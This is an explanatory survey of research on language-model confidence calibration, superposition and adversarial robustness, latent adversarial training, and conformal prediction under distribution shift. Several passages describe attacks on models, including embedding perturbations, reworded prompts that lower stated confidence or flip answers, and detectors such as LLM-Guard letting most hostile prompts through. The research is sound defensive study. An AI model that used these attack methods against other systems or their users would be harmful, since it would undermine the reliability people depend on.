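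In practice, the two accounts differ in who can fix the problem. Someone with access to a model's activations can correct its confidence ratings today, without waiting for benchmark designers to agree on a new scoring rule. Changing the rewards could make accurate confidence part of the model itself, which would remove the need for a separate probe. Researchers could test how the accounts fit together by training copies of one base model with different rewards and comparing their internal directions. If rewarding honest ratings brought stated confidence closer to the internal accuracy signal, that would support both accounts.

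### Comparison with temperature scaling

None of the three methods for using internal signals was tested against temperature scaling or an equivalent adjustment to stated confidence. The table compares what each method can do in principle.

| Method | What it adjusts | Needs access to activations | Can change the chosen answer | Adjustment depends on the question's activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
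| Temperature scaling | all logits, by one factor | no | no | no |
| Zhao and colleagues | ten components, by a common rule | yes | no | no |
| Miao and Ungar | stated confidence | yes | no | yes |
| CORAL | option probabilities | yes | yes | yes |

When a model is generally overconfident, temperature scaling may remove most of the ECE, so a large reduction from an internal method is weak evidence that the internals were necessary. Internal methods may discriminate better between right and wrong answers, because a probe can lower confidence on the particular questions the model is likely to get wrong, while temperature scaling mostly shifts confidence in the same direction on all questions. CORAL also improves accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot do.

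A fair experiment would give every method the same labeled questions and compare the probe with temperature scaling for token probabilities, a fitted curve for stated confidence, and a classifier that sees only the text. It would report AUROC or an ordinary Brier score as well as ECE, since the PopQA results show that ECE can improve while the ratings become less informative. If the probe still performed best, that would be good evidence that reading a model's internals improves calibration beyond what its outputs allow. Current evidence supports the weaker claim that internal signals can produce better-calibrated confidence than a model gives without correction.

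It is also unclear whether the findings apply to frontier models. All of these experiments on confidence used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Miao and Ungar acknowledge that larger models may not represent accuracy and stated confidence in separate directions. The tasks were mostly multiple-choice or had short, checkable answers. Models that write long chains of reasoning before answering could also gain or lose information about their accuracy as they reason, and a probe applied at the end of the prompt would miss this change.

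Output tests give some indication of how frontier models behave, but not why. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. It also reports that an earlier series of tests classified the stated confidence of seven frontier models as invalid. By contrast, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent agents were noticeably better calibrated than those of early 2024. Frontier developers could run the same probes on their own models, but outside researchers usually lack the necessary access.

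## Interpretability and adversarial robustness

The idea that interpretable models are also robust comes mostly from research on image classifiers. The standard defense against adversarial examples is adversarial training. For each training image, the developer searches for a small change that raises the model's error, then trains the model to label the changed image correctly. In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues reported that adversarial training also made networks easier to interpret. As Gorton and Lewis (2025) summarize the finding in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, the networks' neurons correspond to concepts people understand.

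Pan and Zhang (2021) worked in the opposite direction. In *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, they trained image classifiers one layer at a time, showing a user what each neuron responded to and keeping only the neurons the user could interpret. They report that the finished models resisted adversarial attacks better. However, their training also penalized large activations and correlated neurons, and either penalty alone might have improved robustness.

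Neither result explains why interpretability and adversarial robustness would go together. Much recent work examines superposition as a possible explanation. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. This makes a network hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated features, and it may also make the network easier to attack.

### How overlapping features create a weakness

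Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied very small networks in which they could see every feature. Each input x is a list of numbers, one per feature, and most of them are zero. The network compresses the list into fewer numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

In one case, the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. This works because rare features are seldom active together, so they seldom interfere with each other.

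The cost is interference. Two neighboring corners of a regular pentagon have a cosine similarity of about 0.3, so activating one feature also makes the other look slightly active. If v_j is the direction of feature j and a_j its true activation, then reading feature j from the activations gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is the interference from the other features. Suppose ten features each overlap feature j by 0.3, and someone changes each of them by 0.1. The readout moves by 10 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.3, although feature j has not changed. If the ten changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the readout would typically move by only about 0.09. A network that ignores any value below 0.2 would therefore usually filter out random noise, but not the changes of an adversary who chooses every sign so that the effects add up.

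Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, allowing changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of real networks, since other good explanations exist. But they noted that if superposition were responsible, robust models would be easier to interpret and would also perform worse, because they would have to represent fewer features.

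### Evidence that superposition causes vulnerability

Gorton and Lewis extended the toy experiments by training 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They varied how often the features were active, which changes the amount of superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. They then tested the reverse effect with adversarial training, and superposition fell along with vulnerability. Features in ordinary networks overlapped about twice as much, on average, as those in robust ones. The robust networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

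No one can set the level of superposition directly in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis tested only whether robustness affects it. They used versions of ResNet-18, a common image network, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, to resist image changes of different sizes. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the networks' activations. With the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. They write that they have no other hypothesis for the lower error. But adversarial training might also lower it by concentrating a network's activity in fewer directions, which would make the activations easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

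Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial images activated more SAE features than clean ones. In the last stage, under the stronger of two attacks, the average was 351 features instead of 126. This is what we would expect if attacks work by slightly changing many overlapping features, although unusual images might activate extra features for other reasons. They conclude that superposition is a major factor in adversarial vulnerability, but acknowledge that they cannot measure how large a factor it is in real networks.

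In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect more cleanly. Their synthetic task gives a network several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, which it must compress into m dimensions before choosing the class with the most evidence in total. The researchers could recompute the right answer after any change to the input, so they knew that a successful attack had caused a real mistake. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the network had as many dimensions as classes, but adding classes while keeping m fixed made it steadily easier to attack.

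The geometry also predicted what the attacks would look like. To push the network from class j to class k, the most effective small change to the input is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

where W_e is the compressing matrix and the w vectors are the directions from which the network reads each class. A standard attack algorithm, which knows nothing of this formula, found changes with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the predicted ones. The same idea may explain why an attack on one model often works on another. When the features in the training data were independent, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When strong correlations in the data forced nearly identical arrangements, 98% transferred.

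Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted which other classes' scores an attack would raise or lower. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded against the wider networks, so something other than overlapping class directions must have contributed. The researchers therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. The narrowest classifiers were also much less accurate than the widest (59% against 89%), so few developers would choose such a design. But strong weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. As it reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from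 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Counting effective features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction with a measure that works when nobody knows a network's true features. They train an SAE on a layer and compute each feature's share of the total activation over many inputs:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}$$

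Here z_{i,s} is the activation of SAE feature i on input s. The number of effective features, F, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and dividing it by the number of neurons, N, gives the measure of superposition:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \quad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \quad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

If four features with equal shares occupy two neurons, then H(p) = ln 4, F = 4 and ψ = 2. If the shares are instead 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, F is about 2.56 and ψ about 1.28, because three of the features are rarely or weakly active. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with superposition calculated directly from the weights. The absolute numbers depend on how the SAE is built, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare networks analyzed in the same way.

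The researchers applied adversarial training to networks of several sizes, and the number of effective features fell in some cases and rose in others. When a network had to distinguish only two classes of simple pictures, the number rose to as much as twice the original. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. The effect also depended on network size. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the number in the late layers rose to as much as four times the original. This increase disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width.

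Bereska and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of the task relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, whereas one already at capacity has to discard some. There were exceptions, as some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class ones, and moderate adversarial training sometimes added features that stronger training then removed. But the main result is hard to reconcile with the simple hypothesis that networks become robust only by giving up superposition.

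### Robust and non-robust features

An older explanation attributes adversarial examples to patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that models rely partly on non-robust features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) describes these as patterns that are predictive on clean data but do not survive small changes. For example, a faint texture might be slightly more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. A classifier that uses it will be more accurate on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can erase the texture without anyone noticing.

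Ilyas and colleagues supported this with an experiment. They altered images so that a model misclassified them, labeled them with the model's wrong answers, and trained a new model on the result. The new model classified unaltered images correctly, so the alterations must have carried information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis reply that superposition would also explain this result, because an attack would consist of interfering combinations of useful features. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

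The explanations differ over what makes a feature fragile. In the older account, a feature is fragile because it is small or faint in the input. Stevinson and colleagues argue that fragility depends on how the network stores the feature. On their account, the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it perpendicular to the directions that decide the answer, and fragile in one where it overlaps them. Their synthetic task supports this, because every piece of evidence in it is a legitimate part of the correct answer and the network is still vulnerable when it has too few dimensions. Both kinds of fragility could exist at once in photographs.

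Elimadi combines the two accounts. He argues that adversarial training makes a network discard its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. To test this, he trained toy networks on 100 artificial features, after designating 30 as robust and 70 as non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every level of sparsity he tried.

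This match is less impressive than it sounds because the experimental setup favored it. Elimadi multiplied the robust features by 6 to make them strong and the others by 0.2 to make them weak. The attacker could change an input by 10% of the average input's length, or at least 0.9 in these experiments, whereas a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, and a network that ignored all of them would lose little accuracy. Elimadi also deliberately chose the four levels of sparsity from the range where adversarial training consistently removed more features than ordinary training did. The experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but not that it explains what happens in real classifiers.

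### Whether the findings conflict

The table compares what each study found when researchers applied adversarial training.

| Study | Networks | Task | What it measured | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis | toy | rebuild 100 features from 20 dimensions | features per dimension | fewer |
| Gorton and Lewis | ResNet-18 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | SAE reconstruction error | lower error |
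| Bereska and colleagues | small image networks | simple pictures, 2 to 10 classes | effective features per neuron | up to 2 times as many with two classes, up to 60% fewer with ten |
| Bereska and colleagues | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | effective features per neuron | fewer in early layers, up to 4 times as many in late ones |
| Elimadi | toy | rebuild 100 features from 20 dimensions | features with non-negligible weights | fewer |

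Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of task. The toy networks have to fit five features into each dimension, and a ResNet-18 that must distinguish 1,000 kinds of object has much less spare capacity than one that must distinguish ten. Superposition therefore fell consistently only in cases where Bereska and colleagues would expect networks to discard features. A direct test would be to apply one measure to the same network as the number of ImageNet classes grows from 10 to 1,000.

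Differences between the measures could also produce an apparent conflict. Reconstruction error describes how well an SAE fits the activations, while F describes how evenly a network spreads its activity over the SAE's features. Neither directly measures the angles between features, which determine interference. A wide network might gain features and still become more robust if it moved the important ones further apart. This would explain how the late layers of a ResNet-18 could quadruple their effective features while the network became more robust. It would also fit Gorton and Lewis's observation that networks with equal amounts of superposition can differ in robustness.

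Elimadi's mechanism can explain the cases where features disappear but not those where they multiply, unless the network replaces each discarded feature with several robust ones. Bereska and colleagues similarly suggest that adversarial training may replace shortcuts with richer features that resemble human concepts. If so, adversarial training could make individual features easier to interpret even as it increased their number. There is reasonably good evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability, but much weaker evidence that real networks become robust by reducing it, because adversarial training changes many things at once and no one has yet reduced superposition alone in a full-sized classifier and measured the effect.

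### From image classifiers to language models

Language models have the conditions for interference. Llama 3 8B, for example, computes logits for more than 128,000 tokens from a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so the tokens' directions must overlap. Bereska and colleagues also found far more effective features than neurons in an early layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, but they did not test the model's robustness.

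The most direct test so far is in Elimadi's second paper, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026). He continued training two copies of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on the same billion tokens. He trained the first copy normally. For the second, half of the training objective came from text whose token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, had been shifted to worsen that copy's predictions. After training, such shifts raised the first copy's prediction loss by 1.64 and the second's by only 0.36.

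The robust model was easier to analyze in some respects. An SAE of the same size reconstructed its activations with 2.65% less error. Elimadi also tested the models on sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a coin to", where the right continuation is the name that appears only once. Both models chose the right name more than 99% of the time, but the robust one had 26% fewer SAE features active at the relevant positions (1,196 against 1,612).

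Fewer active features need not mean a simpler mechanism, so Elimadi also measured circuits, the sets of connections that carry out a task. He kept the k most important connections as they were and replaced the values on all the others with values from a version of the sentence with the names swapped. If Y is the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

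$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}) - Y(\text{swapped})}{Y(\text{original}) - Y(\text{swapped})}$$

For example, if Y is 3 for the original sentence, −3 for the swapped one and 2.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 5.4/6, or 90%. The table shows the smallest number of connections, among the sizes Elimadi tested, at which each model reached a given level of faithfulness. The whole model has 32,491 connections.

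| Faithfulness | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model is at least as easy to analyze as the robust one if a rough account of the behavior is enough, but a nearly complete account requires about half of the ordinary model's connections and only 6% of the robust model's. The robust models also needed fewer connections at 90% and 95% when Elimadi varied the strength of the adversarial training and when he used a different text dataset. This is the best evidence that robustness helps interpretability in a language model. However, a circuit of 2,000 connections is still a lot for a person to understand, and Elimadi did not test whether people found the robust model's features more meaningful.

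The robust model also did worse on a second task, which requires choosing a year later than one in the prompt. Its score fell from 0.671 to 0.442, on a scale where 0 means the model has no useful preference. The score fell steadily as the models became more robust. Elimadi therefore treats only the task with names as a fair comparison. The decline is consistent with the trade-off that Elhage and colleagues predicted, but it could also have other causes.

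He also found that as robustness increased, the variation in the model's activations became concentrated in fewer directions. He treats this as confirmation, without relying on an SAE, that the representations are simpler. But the finding also makes the alternative explanation for the ResNet-18 results more plausible, since an SAE should have less trouble with activations that vary in fewer directions. Both explanations could be true if activations vary in fewer directions because networks drop features, but the GPT-2 measurements cannot show that this happened.

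Two differences limit how far the image results carry over. First, text changes only in discrete steps, unlike an image, so a chatbot user cannot shift an embedding slightly in any direction. Resistance to such shifts is therefore only indirect evidence of resistance to hostile prompts. Second, an image classifier that labels a truck as a car has interpreted its input incorrectly, whereas a chatbot that complies with a harmful request may have interpreted the request correctly and still failed to refuse. Interference between features could contribute to both failures, but a chatbot might also fail to refuse because it was trained to be helpful with too few examples of when to decline.

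The effect may also depend on model size. GPT-2 Small is a small network for the difficult task of predicting ordinary text, so the drop in active features fits the explanation that crowded networks discard some. Bereska and colleagues raise the possibility that very large models don't have this limit. If so, adversarial training might add features to frontier models, giving researchers more to catalog.

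### Defenses that train on internal representations

Searching for adversarial prompts is slow because the possible edits to a text are discrete. Many developers of defenses therefore perturb the model's internal vectors instead, where they can calculate the most damaging direction. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes one such method, latent adversarial training. It treats the model as two parts, f, which turns the input x into activations, and a second part, g, which turns activations into an output. In symbols, the aim is roughly

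$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y\bigr)$$

The inner step finds a change δ to the activations that pushes the model towards bad behavior, and the outer step adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives the desired response y despite that change. Researchers hope that activations represent concepts more abstractly than words do, so that one internal change can stand in for many different hostile prompts.

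*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that latent adversarial training improves robustness but needs more than 150,000 training examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. It proposes training on abstract personality traits instead of specific harmful behaviors, and reports comparable robustness from 1,000 times fewer examples, which would be about 150. If this result holds up, it would suggest that some general disposition inside the model affects how it responds to many kinds of attack. Usefulness still needs to be measured separately from robustness, because matching the robustness with fewer examples does not by itself mean that the model stays equally useful.

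Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, perturb the embeddings and give the hardest examples more weight. Suppose three perturbed examples produce losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0. Ordinary training minimizes their average, 0.4, and might neglect the third. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the loss becomes 0.64, mostly from the third example. The method limits how unequal the weights can become so that a few extreme cases do not dominate. Zhang and colleagues write that language models remain vulnerable to new kinds of attack despite progress on safety training. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that adversarial training strengthens a model against the types of attack used in training, which may not include those it meets later.

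These defenses change a model's internals, but most don't require anyone to understand them. An algorithm can find the most damaging internal direction without anyone knowing what it represents, just as it can find the most damaging change to an image's pixels. The success of these defenses is therefore not evidence that interpretability improves robustness. Stronger evidence would come from comparing two defenses that differ only in whether an interpretation is used to choose which features to protect. The defense that uses the interpretation would have to perform better on attacks that were not in either one's training, without a greater loss of ordinary performance.

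According to Elimadi, a study by García-Carrasco and colleagues used a known circuit in GPT-2 Small to locate the components that adversarial examples affect. A developer could act on that diagnosis. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses information about circuits in adversarial training. Its defense learns small edits to the activations instead of retraining all the weights, and it works best when the edits cover a run of tokens at the end of the text and avoid the last few layers. The paper reports a better balance between robustness and computation than earlier methods. This is a practical use for knowledge of a model's structure, but its main claimed benefit is less computation for the same kind of training.

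## Whether confidence stays accurate when inputs change

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, whatever that accuracy is, so it can lose robustness and stay calibrated. Suppose a bank's model answers two-way questions with a confidence of 0.90 but is right only 75% of the time, so its developers use temperature scaling with T = 2 to lower its confidence to 0.75. The bank then opens abroad, where the model is right only 60% of the time. If its confidence also falls to 0.60, the model is not robust but is still calibrated, and users can see that they should check more of its answers. If its confidence stays at 0.75, it is overconfident by 0.15.

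In the second case, the temperature that the developers correctly chose for home leaves the model overconfident abroad. Lowering a confidence of 0.90 to 0.60 takes a T of about 5.4, and they could find that value only with labeled questions from the new country. The model could instead be robust but underconfident, if it were still right 75% of the time abroad but unfamiliar phrasing lowered its confidence to 0.60.

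### Image classifiers on distorted pictures

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known test of calibration under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They wanted a model to stay calibrated as its accuracy fell, so that users could tell from its confidence when an input was unfamiliar. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity.

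Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortions became stronger. Temperature scaling produced a low expected calibration error (ECE) on mildly distorted images, but ECE rose significantly with stronger distortion. Temperature scaling was still clearly better than no correction.

Ensembles' confidence stayed more accurate under strong distortion. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. This probably helped because networks that agree about familiar images often disagree about strange ones. If two networks give the same label probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35, the average is a more cautious 0.65. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the ensemble's advantage was not simply due to its larger size. But training five large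 language models to get one confidence score would be very expensive.

A method can be less accurate than others on ordinary inputs and still give better confidence when the inputs change. Ovadia and colleagues compared methods on handwritten digits, and the least accurate on ordinary digits was a form of Bayesian inference that learns a range of values for each weight. When they strongly rotated or moved the digits, this method had the best Brier score by a wide margin, because it was much less often confidently wrong.

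### Language models in new languages and domains

Researchers now run similar tests on language models by fitting a confidence method to one kind of question and measuring it on another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests a method that learns from agreement between a model's answers instead of from labels. In eight experiments, the researchers fitted the method to mathematics problems in one group of languages and tested it on problems in another, such as from Romance to non-Romance languages. On the new languages, its ECE was 0.08 and its Brier score 0.14, compared with 0.14 and 0.17 for the models' token probabilities. This comparison covers only results after the shift, so it does not measure how much error the shift added.

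Another version of the method, which starts from token probabilities, had a low ECE on familiar data but did worse than the uncorrected token probabilities when the researchers moved it between mathematics datasets. They suggest that the relationship between token probability and agreement changes from one dataset to the next. For Ovadia and colleagues' image classifiers, temperature scaling became less useful under shift but still beat no correction. The mathematics result is more worrying because it means that a correction fitted to familiar questions can be worse than none.

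Training a model to state its confidence more accurately seems to carry over to some new subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give accurate confidence ratings before and after they reason about a problem. The training used mathematics problems, and calibration consistently improved on difficult science questions (GPQA) and trivia (TriviaQA). The researchers also tested short factual questions (SimpleQA), which they treat as a more extreme shift and discuss separately. They write that calibration outside the training data "remains challenging".

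Results like these depend on how different the new questions are. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its method remained effective when the researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-E, a set of easier school science questions, and tested it on ARC-C, SciQ and CSQA. ARC-C is the harder half of the same science benchmark, and all three test sets normally use multiple-choice questions, so the shift is fairly mild. On distorted images, the method had a lower ECE than most, but not all, competing methods at every level of distortion.

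When the subject of the questions changes, the answer format often changes too, and either can disturb a model's confidence. Kim and Kang found that changing only the text before an answer can greatly alter a model's token confidence. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tests four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on free-form answers and keeps the format fixed, so that only the distribution of questions changes. This design is useful because, if both changed at once, researchers could not tell whether the model was unsure of the new subject or its confidence score was reacting to a new prompt.

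### Altered inputs and stated confidence

A calibrated model should become less confident when rewording a question makes it less accurate. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested this with film reviews that other researchers had altered to make models misjudge their sentiment. The alterations lowered accuracy, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%. Obadinma and Zhu conclude that stated confidence is generally robust to such changes. "Stable" would be more accurate, because a model becomes overconfident if its confidence stays high while its accuracy falls.

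They then altered inputs to lower stated confidence while keeping each question's meaning similar. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on 200 examples from each dataset, covering medical questions, common misconceptions and questions that need several steps of reasoning. A smaller set of tests used Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The table gives the results for one type of wording change, averaged over datasets and ways of asking for confidence.

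| Model | Average fall in confidence (points) | Questions where confidence fell | Fall on those questions (points) | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 | 42.5% | 17.6 | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.7 | 32.5% | 13.2 | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8 | 37.9% | 11.1 | 13.3% | 32.5% |

Average confidence fell only slightly because it did not drop at all on most questions. The changed answers seem more serious, since even GPT-4o changed about one in eight of its right answers, and the two smaller models changed more than two in five. Text added to a model's standing instructions had a larger but much less consistent effect, lowering average confidence by almost 30 points in the worst case and hardly at all in others. The attacks lowered confidence most on questions where the answer also changed, which suggests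 that models are most vulnerable when they are uncertain.

In another test, Obadinma and Zhu removed words from each question, starting with the most important. The answers changed more often as more words were removed. Average confidence fluctuated but stayed within 15% of its original level, even when most of the question was missing. A person who could read only a few words of a question would presumably be much less sure of the answer. Explicit instructions about how confident to be produced very large shifts in confidence. Stated confidence in these models therefore seems to depend more on how the prompt asks for it than on whether the model has enough information to answer.

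Four defenses against the attack mostly failed on Llama-3-8B. Two of them alter the prompt before the model sees it, to try to break up any hostile text. One paraphrases the prompt, and the other, SmoothLLM, makes random changes to it. Neither reduced the attack's effect much, and both also changed the model's confidence on harmless prompts, sometimes by tens of points. The other two defenses, a filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability and a tool called LLM-Guard, try to detect hostile prompts and block them. In most cases, both let through the majority of the prompts that had lowered the model's confidence.

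Obadinma and Zhu studied only attacks that lower confidence. They expect attacks that raise it to have less effect, because models already state such high confidence. Attacks that raise confidence are probably more dangerous, though, because unwarranted certainty can lead users to act on a wrong answer, while unwarranted doubt mainly wastes their time. All four models they tested are also several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently.

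### Answer sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction gives users a set of possible answers in place of a single answer with a confidence rating. The method guarantees that the set will contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time, however good or bad the model is. In the version called split conformal prediction, developers set aside some labeled questions that they did not use for training. For each one, they calculate a score that is high when the right answer fits the model's prediction poorly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right answer. With n questions and an allowed error rate of α, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where

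$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 questions and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new question x, the set contains every answer y whose score s(x, y) is no higher than the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x, y) \le q \,\}$$

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.8, so the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. If it gives the first option 0.9, the set contains only that one. A poor model will satisfy the guarantee by returning large sets, which may be of little use.

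The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, which means that any ordering of the questions is equally likely. The score of the right answer to a new question is then equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 earlier scores. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right answer. This 90% is an average over questions, so the sets might contain the right answer for 99% of easy questions and only 60% of hard ones.

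Questions from another country are not exchangeable with questions from the home country. If the model does worse on the foreign questions, their right answers tend to have higher scores, and more than 10% of those answers will exceed the threshold. The method based on agreement between answers also has a guarantee that does not assume a particular data distribution, but *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* notes that the guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift.

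*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows how to restore the guarantee for one kind of shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between an input and its right answer does not. The method gives each earlier question a weight, w, equal to how common such questions are in the new setting divided by how common they were in the old one. The share of the total weight that belongs to question i is

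$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

where x is the new question. The developer then goes up the list of scores until these shares add up to at least 90%, and uses that score as the threshold. If every weight is 1, this gives the 90th of 99 scores again.

For example, suppose that 66 of the bank's 99 questions are about accounts and 33 are about loans, and that abroad the proportions are reversed. For simplicity, suppose that every loan question has a higher score than every account question. The ordinary threshold is then the 90th smallest score, which is the 24th smallest loan score. It covers all new account questions and about 71% of new loan questions, or 90% of all questions at home but only 80% abroad. Weighting counts each account question as half a question and each loan question as two. This raises the threshold to the 95th smallest score, which covers about 85%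 of loan questions and 90% of all questions abroad. The higher threshold restores the guarantee but gives users larger sets.

Reweighting works only if the right answers stay the same. If the bank charges different fees abroad, the same question has a different answer there, and reweighting the old questions cannot correct for that. It also cannot help with types of question that never came up at home. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) extends the weighted approach to some cases where the relationship between inputs and answers also changes. Other methods adjust the coverage level over time. *Robust Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift via Physics-Informed Structural Causal Model* (2024) describes one that uses the rate of past misses to set the level for the next step. This method requires someone to find out the right answers soon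 after the model responds.

Estimating the weights is especially difficult for text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, divide a shift into a part that researchers can observe and a part that they cannot, and note that established corrections address only the first. For example, two customers might type the same question about a loan but need different answers because of circumstances they did not mention. Lin and colleagues calculate bounds on a model's worst performance for a given strength of the hidden variables. Such a bound is less satisfying than a 90% guarantee, but it does not assume that researchers have observed everything that changed.

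### Whether probes work on new data

A model's activations might provide a more stable signal than its outputs. If a network represented the correctness of its answers the same way for every subject, a probe trained on trivia would also work on medicine. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on statements about several subjects, and the probes accurately classified statements about another. But when Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) repeated the test with small changes, such as adding "not" to the statements, accuracy fell by roughly 20%.

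Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, ran a much broader test. They first improved the probes by applying them to the tokens that contain the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. When trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, the probes had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95 across three datasets and two models. The best logit-based scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.89.

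Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely did better than the logits, which need no training, so the results are weak evidence of a general signal for truth. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts or using common sense. Orgad and colleagues also counted a probe as successful if it ranked answers backwards, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. This is reasonable for finding out whether any signal is present, but in practice such a probe would tend to flag correct answers as errors.

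Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, examined why probes often fail to transfer between tasks. They trained probes on seven datasets, mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes transferred among three sets of factual questions but generally not to biology or mathematics. Their directions were similar where transfer succeeded, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 between two of the factual datasets, and mostly below 0.5 elsewhere. Across pairs of datasets, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer performance was 0.59.

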